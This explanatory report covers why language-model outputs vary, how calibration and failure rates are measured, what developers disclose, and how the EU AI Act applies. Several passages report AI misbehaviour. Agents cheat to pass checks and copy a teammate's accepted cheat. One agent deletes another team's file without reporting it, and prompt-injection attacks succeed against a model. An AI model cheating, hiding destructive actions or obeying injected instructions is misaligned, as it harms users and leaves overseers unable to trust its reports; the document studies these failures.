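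*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the confidence figure a model states is also generated text, and that a model learns from its training the phrases people use when they feel sure, but not how accurate those people turn out to be.

However, the internal activity that produced each token's probabilities can influence later tokens, and the probes described earlier can estimate semantic entropy from this activity in a single run. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites research that found a confidence signal forming automatically while a model answers. The model stores this signal near the answer and retrieves it when asked to give its confidence as a number. The signal explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. Other research the paper cites found that models encode calibration and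 stated confidence in separate directions of their internal activity. A model could therefore have good information about its chance of error and still state its confidence inaccurately.

A model's confidence can be useful without self-knowledge, since anyone can guess that an obscure founding date is harder to recall than the capital of France. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore requires a model to report on itself better than a different model could from the same text. In one of its tests, models judge the temperature used to generate a sentence. This is difficult because software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores.

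By this standard, the evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. In another experiment, researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a choice, then asked them what weights they used. The reported weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real ones, where 1 would be perfect, although the models may have been recalling a learned fact about themselves instead of observing the decision. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Song and colleagues, who found that a model's judgments about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

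These findings are compatible with the failures reported in *SelfReflect*. A model can hedge using only a signal that its answer is unreliable, but a summary of its possible answers also requires information about what the other answers are.

### Training models to report uncertainty

Changing the prompt does not reliably remove overconfidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, so researchers have turned to training. Ordinary training rewards a model for a right answer and nothing else, which makes a confident guess as good as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence q with each answer and uses the reward

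reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.30 if the model states 100 per cent, 0.25 if it states 50 per cent, and 0.21 if it states 70 per cent. Stating the true chance always gives the smallest penalty.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, measured the effect of this reward on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On medical diagnosis, the expected calibration error was 0.34 after ordinary training and 0.02 after training with the new reward. On programming tasks, the reward lowered it only from 0.56 to 0.53.

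They also trained the model to list three answers in one run, each with a confidence. For a feverish, underweight patient coughing blood, it gave tuberculosis 40 per cent, and pneumonia and bronchitis 30 per cent each. These confidences estimate how likely each diagnosis is to be right, because the training compares them with the right answers, not with the model's samples. The model might name tuberculosis in much more than 40 per cent of separate runs, so the list may not be the summary that Kirchhof and colleagues wanted, although it looks like one.

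The method can also mislead. On trivia questions with essential information removed, the model's three answers included the right one only 27 per cent of the time, yet its confidences in them tended to add up to 100 per cent. A user would wrongly conclude that one of the three must be right.

Training models to express uncertainty that matches their own samples has worked better than training them to summarise those samples. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* samples a model's answers, adds hedges that reflect how often those answers conflict, and trains the model on the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports faithfulness scores of 0.82 and 0.83 for two small models, well above the usual range for leading models. But when Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries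 of its own samples, its score improved on the training questions and barely changed on new ones. The model seems to have memorised particular summaries without learning how to describe its range of answers.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a mismatch between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour can be fixed by changing either one. Most of these methods change the description, but *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the behaviour by rewarding sampled answers that agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. If this works, disagreement becomes a better warning of error, but users have to run the model several times to see it.

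## Failure rates and rare failures

Most users never measure how often a system fails. They rely on a published figure such as "90 per cent accurate", which usually comes from running the system on many test tasks and counting the successes. The figure doesn't show whether the failures are spread over all the tasks or confined to a few.

### Two meanings of "90 per cent accurate"

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. System A succeeds at each task in 90 per cent of runs, while system B always succeeds at 90 of the tasks and always fails at the other ten. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but running each task eight times reveals the difference. If the runs are independent, the chance that system A succeeds at a given task all eight times is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, so it will do so on about 43 tasks, compared with 90 for system B.

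System A can fail on any task, but trying again usually works. System B always fails on the same tasks, so trying again never helps, but a user who learns which tasks those are can avoid them.

Two measures separate these cases. Pass@k is the share of tasks with at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the share with k successes in k runs. If task t succeeds with probability pₜ, then on average

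pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pₜᵏ

The table adds a system C, which always succeeds at 80 tasks and succeeds at the other 20 half the time:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | over 99.9% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% | 80% |

Pass@k is useful to people who can easily recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate eight solutions and keep one that passes. Pass^k is more useful to a business whose agent issues refunds without supervision, because it gives the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result. Someone who asks a single question once needs only the success rate on questions like theirs.

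Raising the observed success rate to the power k tends to overestimate pass^k when there are few runs. For a task that succeeds in nine runs out of ten, this method estimates pass^8 as 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. But across many tasks whose true success rate is 90 per cent, each run ten times, the estimates average 55 per cent, because the tasks that happen to succeed every time pull the average up. The standard remedy is to calculate the share of possible groups of eight runs that contain only successes. Ten runs form 45 groups of eight, and nine of them leave out the single failure, so the estimate for the task with nine successes is 20 per cent. Across the same set of tasks, these estimates average out to the correct 43 per cent.

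### Stable averages, unstable tasks

Real systems fall between A and B. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,460 tasks in which a model acts as a person described in a long profile. For example, a model playing a vegan might have to order a meal. The task doesn't mention the diet, and the model passes if the order contains no animal products. The tasks come in four formats: questionnaires, chats, websites and desktop programs.

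The researchers ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three times on every task. In each format, a model's pass rate had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 percentage points across the three runs. Yet two runs gave the same result on only 74.3 to 92.0 per cent of the tasks. The rest changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, and the changes in the two directions largely cancelled out in the average.

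Huang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two runs with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa would be about 0 for a system like A, where every task has the same success rate, and 1 for a system like B, where every task always succeeds or always fails. GPT-6 Luna passed 60 per cent of the chat tasks, so two runs would agree on 52 per cent of them by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). Its kappa was 0.47, which means two runs agreed on about 75 per cent. Across both models and all formats, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. Some of this instability comes from the simulated conversation partner and the model that judged the chats, which also vary between runs.

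Coding agents' results can vary between runs even at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) had agents build 50 web projects, each a chain of up to 20 tasks. An agent based on the model MiniMax M2.7 went through the projects twice. The only planned difference was that in one run, it got extra feedback on some projects after a failed first attempt. Its first-attempt success rates were similar, at 18.0 and 16.4 per cent, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent) had different results in the two runs. With another model, GLM-5, 104 of 820 tasks did.

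Yang and colleagues attribute these changes to the tools rather than sampling. For example, an agent that contacts a web server before it has finished starting gets an error and takes a different path. They treat every change as noise, because the extra feedback came only after the first attempt. But an agent that fails a task twice has to skip the rest of the project, so feedback that helps it pass one task can also change the results of later ones. The feedback may therefore have caused some of the 113 changes. It can't explain all of them, since one project that never received any fell from 50 to 25 per cent.

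### Failures too rare to see

If a system fails once in 10,000 runs on average, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failures.

The arithmetic used earlier for matching answers also applies to clean runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs n runs without a failure, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

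| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If a single failure turns up along the way, the tester needs about 47,000 runs to support the same limit of 1 in 10,000.

Someone who makes ten requests a day would need more than eight years to reach 30,000, and the provider would replace the model many times before then. The calculation also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the requests that matter. A person who mostly asks for help with emails learns little about how the same system handles questions about medical doses. The failure might even happen every time someone makes one unusual request, which accounts for one in 10,000 requests, and never otherwise.

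A failure that almost no user has seen can still be common across a whole service. At 100 million requests a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 failures a day. Some of the people affected describe them online, and *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 such reports about AI agents. A language model classed 40.7 per cent of them as negligible and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many runs went well, and people are probably more likely to post about a deleted database than a minor annoyance. The reports, which the site hasn't verified, are more useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong.

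### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Researchers can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure without waiting for it to occur in ordinary runs. One method divides the path to the failure into stages and estimates the rate of each. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files only after it has confused two folders. It confuses them in 1 run out of 100, and it deletes the files in 1 out of 100 of those runs. In 1,000 runs, the researchers would see about ten confusions. They could restart each of those ten runs 100 times from the point of confusion, and would see about ten deletions in the 1,000 restarts. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. If they used 2,000 ordinary runs, they would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no deletions.

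Another method, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. Each failing output x counts not as one failure but as

weight = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is its probability under the real system and q(x) its probability under the altered one. Suppose the real model starts a delete command with probability 0.0001, and the researchers raise this to 0.1. About 100 of 1,000 runs will then contain the command. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, for a total of 0.1 in 1,000 runs, which is again 1 in 10,000.

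Both methods need access that ordinary users of a commercial chatbot lack, either to restart a run partway or to see and change token probabilities. They also work best for failures already anticipated. If the agent sometimes deletes files without first confusing the folders, the estimate from stages will be too low.

Researchers can also measure the failure rate on many prompts and use the pattern among the worst ones to estimate the rate on prompts they haven't tried. This assumes that the untried prompts follow the same pattern, which may not hold. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests how often agents cheat, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find.

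### Consistency, predictability and severity

A success rate treats a spelling mistake in a report and a wrongly issued refund as the same thing, one failure each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a more detailed scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They measure four properties separately:

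- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool breaks or data arrive in a new format.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success and is higher for successes than for failures.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

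The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The tests also included five rewordings of each task, and tool faults with a probability of 20 per cent.

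For each task, consistency of outcome is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, which is intended, since the researchers want to measure reliability separately from ability. Five runs make agents look somewhat steadier than they are. A task that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

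All the models were only modestly consistent in their outcomes, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but some failed when a request was merely reworded. Confidence matched success better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, however, confidence did not get better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

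The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Most of the gain was on τ-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that average, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would still score highly. They calculate it as

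safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Even this can hide the difference that matters most. An agent that commits minor violations in 8 per cent of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits grave violations in 2 per cent. Users need to see both numbers. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

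The test is too small to show much about rare violations. It ran each of 26 tasks five times, and by the rule of three, a clean record over those 130 runs is compatible with a violation rate of up to 2.3 per cent. Aviation regulators, whose practice inspired the scheme, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The results also depend on the language model that judged the violations and on the single agent program used for each set of tasks.

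Others have begun to adopt these measures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that financial firms run each test repeatedly, report how often errors occur and how severe they are, and set minimum acceptable results before testing starts. It keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

An agent needs to be more reliable when no one checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable if it acts alone.

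### Failures that users can recognise

*Invented facts* are often specific and sound like observations. In an early version of WatchPoint, a program inspected a web-page calculator that a coding agent had built, and GLM-5 explained the findings to the agent. On one task, the program connected to the wrong place, and GLM-5 falsely reported that the page showed a blog, that a button was missing and that the server had a critical failure. The agent abandoned a nearly correct solution and spent more than 40 steps on problems that didn't exist. Across the project, its first-attempt successes fell from 11 out of 20 to 4. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by giving the agent the program's raw measurements without GLM-5's interpretation. Users can similarly ask for the quotation, log entry or page behind a claim and check it directly. Running the request again may expose an invention, but not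 one that the model repeats every time.

*Dropped instructions* are easy to miss because the rest of the output complies. Some tasks in AgentPersonaBench test several traits at once. In one, the model plays a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and avoids error handling, and a program checks its code for all three. Across six OpenAI models, the output still met at least one requirement in 71 to 88 per cent of failed multi-trait tasks. These traits were part of a profile, not direct orders, so models may do better with explicit instructions. But a long list of instructions is hard to follow in full even when each one is easy. If a model follows each instruction 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of three 73 per cent of the time and all of ten only 35 per cent. Checking the output against each instruction is safer than judging it as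 a whole.

*Compounding errors* arise in long tasks, where each step builds on earlier ones. If every step must succeed, each with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, an agent completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time. To complete it 90 per cent of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.5 per cent per step.

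This formula is too pessimistic for agents that notice and repair their mistakes. In WatchPoint, a second attempt with the error messages but without the extra feedback raised GLM-5's success rate from 25.0 to 44.5 per cent. The gain was large partly because each task completed on the second attempt let the agent go on to the next. In one project, another agent got past an early failure with the help of extra feedback and then completed eight more tasks. Users therefore gain most from checking the early steps of a long task, before the agent builds on them. A late result that depends on an unconfirmed early claim is a sign of trouble.

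### Cheating rates for individual models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that compares models on safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or cheating to pass a check. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

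| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Like "90 per cent accurate", the averages also don't show how the failures are distributed. A rate of about 4 per cent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or always in one of the 25 and never in the others. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for a company to judge how closely the items resemble its own work. Faisal notes that Gray Swan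 pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

An agent's failure rate can change greatly with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Later, the agents worked on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. A company that plans to run agents in teams would have to test the team, because a rate measured on single agents may not hold.

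## What developers disclose to users

Developers can rerun their models freely, so they are best placed to know how much the answers vary. Users depend on what developers publish and on the settings they can change in a product. A chat window usually lets them choose the model, and sometimes how long it reasons, but not the temperature or seed. Programmers have traditionally had more control through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all removed some of that control.

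### Settings that have gone

OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-6*, lists temperature, top-p and token probabilities as unsupported whenever the model reasons before it answers. Programmers therefore cannot use these settings with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason. They can use them with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is turned off.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 fails if it sets the temperature to anything but the default. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026, meaning that it advises against using the setting and may remove it. Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that later generations of Gemini will return an error if a request sets the temperature.

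Google advises programmers not to change the temperature, warning in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* that values below 1 can make the model loop or do worse at mathematics and reasoning. Some programmers had set the temperature to zero to get repeatable results. Anthropic says zero never guaranteed identical outputs, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026).

Losing token probabilities matters more to anyone who wants to know the output distribution. If the job-offer chatbot answered immediately with "yes" or "no", one request that returned token probabilities would show the 70/30 split. Without them, it would take about 320 runs to estimate the 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points.

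With a reasoning model, however, token probabilities could mislead, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it. "No" might have a probability of 99 per cent even if most other runs end in "yes". Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* presents these probabilities to developers as "a direct measure of the model's confidence". That is an overstatement even for a model that doesn't reason, because the probabilities also depend on wording and can be high for errors that the model repeats every time.

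### Repeatability and versions

In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that identified the model and server configuration behind each answer. It told programmers that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all matched. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both features as deprecated and adds that "Determinism is not guaranteed." According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the company's newer interface has no seed setting.

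Losing the fingerprint may matter more than losing the seed. A seed could never ensure identical outputs on a busy server, but when the fingerprint changed, programmers knew that something on OpenAI's side had changed and could suspect an update instead of random variation.

Other companies that offer a seed do not guarantee repeatable outputs either. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, describes the seed as a "best effort" and warns that requests allowing longer outputs are generally less repeatable. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, describes the seed for Google's models in similar terms.

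Programmers can choose a model version by name, and some OpenAI names include a release date. But a request doesn't always go to the model it names. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The sample code in Google's *Content generation parameters* requests Gemini 3.5 Flash with the temperature set to 0 and the seed set to 5. A program that sent this request through the rerouted API would now get answers, with no error message, from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature according to Schmalbach.

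Anthropic handles retired models differently. It announced in June 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and requests for that model now return an error. The error stops the customer's software until someone fixes it, but it can't go unnoticed. Google announced its rerouting in a public list of changes, which helps only the programmers who read it. People who use those programmers' products are unlikely to see it.

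The main remaining setting is effort, which controls how much a model reasons. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the default as medium, down from high in the previous model. A company that upgrades by changing only the model's name in its software therefore lowers the effort level too, unless it had set one. The effort level doesn't indicate how much the answers vary.

### Test results in system cards

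Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. A typical entry gives an average score. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know how many tasks the test had, how many times the developer ran each one, and what the error bar covers.

If a model scores 80 per cent on 500 tasks, each run once, the usual 95 per cent error bar is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Running each task ten times narrows it to about 1.1 points if every task has the same chance of success. If the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others, the extra runs don't narrow it at all, because they only repeat the first results. A model card that reports "5,000 runs" without the number of tasks could therefore make a score look more precise than it is.

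Some developers report results for repeated attempts as well as an average. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with up to ten and 63.0 per cent with up to 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks much more reliably than others. Users could not have learned about this variation, or the risk from a persistent attacker, from the single-attempt figure alone.

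### Four routes to transparency

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, listed four ways to inform people about a model. Applied to the job-offer chatbot, they might produce these statements:

| Route | What the user might learn |
|---|---|
| Model reporting | Which version answered, with what settings, and that the same question can bring different answers |
| Evaluation results | How often repeated runs agree on questions about job offers |
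| Explanations | Mentioning the long commute raises the chance of "no" from 10 to 30 per cent |
| Communicated uncertainty | About three in ten answers to this question are "no" |

The last statement describes only the range of answers, not how likely the chatbot is to be right.

Liao and Vaughan distinguish between a functional understanding of a system, which covers what it can do and where it fails, and a mechanistic understanding, which covers how it works. Model reports mostly support functional understanding, and explanations mostly support mechanistic understanding. Someone deciding whether to trust a recommendation may need only a functional understanding.

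They also explain that language models are harder to document than older software because developers can't anticipate everything a model will do and often don't disclose the details of updates. A product may also combine several models with a search engine and filters, and a change to any part can change its answers. A report on the model alone would not cover changes to the other parts. In the Reddit Answers study, for example, most of the variation seemed to come from the posts the search selected.

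Their paper offers more open questions than finished methods, and researchers have since worked on each route. The studies of prompt changes described earlier produce explanations that cover many outputs. *SelfReflect* tests whether a summary conveys a model's range of answers, and Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy.

### Designing for variation

*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at IBM, considers how a product's interface should handle variation in outputs. It uses the term "generative variability" for the tendency of outputs to differ in character or quality when the input stays the same. This variability conflicts with a long-standing rule of interface design that the same action should have the same result.

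One of their six principles is to help users manage this variability. A product can generate several outputs, keep a history of them, let users sort and label them, and show how they differ. Another principle concerns mental models, the ideas people have about how a system works. Under it, designers should tell users that the same input may produce different outputs. Other principles include making uncertainty visible and letting users control the number of outputs and the random seed.

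Showing users several different outputs is more useful for some tasks than others. Weisz and colleagues distinguish between exploring possibilities and producing one output that meets set criteria. They also suggest that explaining why a system produced an output may matter less when the user only wants a good result. This is easier to accept when the user can judge the result by looking at it. Someone choosing a logo can do that, and benefits from seeing four designs. Someone who asks about a medicine dose and gets four different numbers can't tell by looking which is right, even if the system displays the differences clearly.

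The evidence for the principles comes from designers. Eighteen design practitioners at IBM looked for examples of the principles in nine products, including ChatGPT and Midjourney, and rated how clear and relevant the principles were. Two product teams then used the principles in their own work. This evidence can show that designers understand the principles and find them practical, but it can't show that users of the resulting products understand variation any better.

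Recent API changes have made some of the advice harder to follow. If a company's model provider no longer accepts a seed, the company can't offer one to its customers, but it can still send the same request several times and show them how the outputs differ.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some disclosures a legal requirement. None of the three articles most relevant here mentions random variation.

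Article 13 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software for screening job applicants. It requires the provider to give deployers, the organisations that use the system, enough information to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could affect its performance. An employer could hardly interpret a rejection without knowing that the software often accepts the same application on another run, so there is a good case that the article covers variation when it is large. The article requires the provider to inform the employer, but not the applicant.

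Under Article 50, which applies more widely, providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. In November 2026, Anthropic extended its text watermark, a hidden pattern of this kind, to three older models. Text from one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may lack the watermark if the programmer has changed the temperature or a related setting. Many text watermarks slightly bias the random choice of tokens, which would explain the exception. Users can learn from a watermark that a model produced a text, but not what else the model might have produced.

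Article 86 gives a person the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects that person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

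The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for all three articles. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027. The date for Article 50 did not change, but the agreement gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their systems' outputs. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so a job applicant probably cannot rely on it before the postponed rules take effect.

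### A rejection that a rerun would have reversed

Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to interview each applicant and rejects everyone who gets a "no". When a rejected applicant asks why, the employer replies that the model found the applicant overqualified and that the company followed its answer. Someone then runs the same application again and gets a "yes". This could easily happen in a close case. For the eight résumés that Macar and colleagues selected because the answers of the model they tested varied, an average of 46 per cent of runs produced a "yes".

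The employer's reply may be true, because a remark about overqualification can lower the chance of an interview. Whether it is also "clear and meaningful" depends on how one reads Article 86.

The phrase "role of the AI system" supports mentioning the variation, because the employer followed every answer and a random draw therefore helped decide who got an interview. An applicant told only that they were overqualified may assume that the same application would fail again, and rewrite a résumé that had almost an even chance of success. Under the Act's preamble, an explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who knew that 46 runs in 100 would have ended in "yes" would have a strong argument for a fresh decision.

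In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which is the EU's privacy law. The case concerned a person who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court interpreted the right to information about automated decisions, and suggested that a company could explain such a decision by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the result were a sampled answer, the company would need many runs to support such a statement.

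On the other side, "the main elements of the decision" most naturally means the considerations that counted for or against the applicant, and a random number is not one of them. Article 86 concerns the decision the employer took and contains no explicit duty to test what else might have happened. Without such tests, the record of a single run would not show that the case was close. Human recruiters are inconsistent too, yet employers don't tell applicants that a different recruiter might have invited them to an interview. Almost any sampled answer could have come out differently, so a general duty to say so might add the same sentence to every rejection letter.

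An employer can rerun a model for a few cents but can't return a recruiter to the same state and ask again, which weakens the comparison between them. Reporting the variation only when it is large would address the worry about a standard sentence. One reversal isn't enough to show that the variation is large, because by the usual 95 per cent standard, a "yes" in a single rerun rules out only probabilities of "yes" below 5 per cent. If 9 of 20 reruns end in "yes", the probability is likely to be between about 23 and 68 per cent, which is enough to show that the case was not clear-cut.

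The article is probably best read as requiring the employer to mention the variation when the model's answer decided the outcome and the odds were anywhere near even. An explanation of the system's role would otherwise omit much of what determined the result. The employer could reasonably leave the variation out if the model would have produced a "no" in 98 per cent of runs, or if a person reviewed the application independently, because chance then had little effect on the result. A court might still read the article more narrowly.

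An employer could avoid much of the problem by running each application through the system several times and sending those with split results to a person. Taking the majority answer would not be enough, because in a close case the majority can also change if the runs are repeated.

### Reasons for disclosing less

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so an answer of 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning, costs about 4 cents. Running the same question ten times costs about 40 cents, which is little for a decision about someone's job. For a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day, nine extra runs per question would add about $36 million a day. Cost is therefore a good reason not to rerun every question, but it doesn't justify failing to rerun important decisions or to publish results from a sample of questions.

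Developers also worry that competitors will train models on their models' outputs, which are more useful for training if they include the written reasoning or token probabilities. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, although programmers can request a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons but returns none of the reasoning text by default, and it may decline requests to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic connects such refusals to its terms against reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs.

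Because of this protection, users and independent researchers can't restart the reasoning to test which steps affected the answer. But the risk of copying doesn't justify withholding everything. A competitor would gain little from learning that a provider had updated a model, or that the model's answers to a certain kind of question disagreed in 30 per cent of runs.

Trade secrecy doesn't automatically override an individual's right to an explanation. In a credit-check case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

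Too much information can make the useful part harder to find. Liao and Vaughan stress that people need different information. A programmer choosing a model might want error bars and version histories, while someone asking for a recipe might want neither. If every message came with a warning that the answer might vary, users would probably learn to ignore it. A product could instead rerun only consequential questions and show the alternatives when they conflict, with the settings and test results on a separate page for those who want them. It would then also need to explain what it means when no alternatives appear, because users might assume the answer was correct when the runs had only agreed.

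## How users respond to variation and uncertainty

Showing users several answers to one question helps only if they understand why the answers differ, and many people think chatbots work in a way that would not produce different answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which reanalyses the data, 45 per cent thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28 per cent chose the most accurate description, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Another 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent believed that a person writes each answer. Regular users were no better informed, with 44 per cent choosing the database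 and 27 per cent choosing the description based on guessing words.

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has little reason to ask a question twice, because a lookup should return the same entry. If the answer changes, they may assume someone has updated the entry. This is an inference, because the pollsters did not ask about repeated questions. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the belief isn't entirely wrong, but their answers can vary even then.

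Using AI seems to teach people little about this. In the same poll, 49 per cent of users and 52 per cent of people who had never used a chatbot knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up (51 per cent overall), a gap too small to mean much. In the summer of 2026, another survey asked 5,154 US adults whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an average of 48 per cent correct for everyone and 49 per cent for daily users, about what guessing would produce. Yet 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults.

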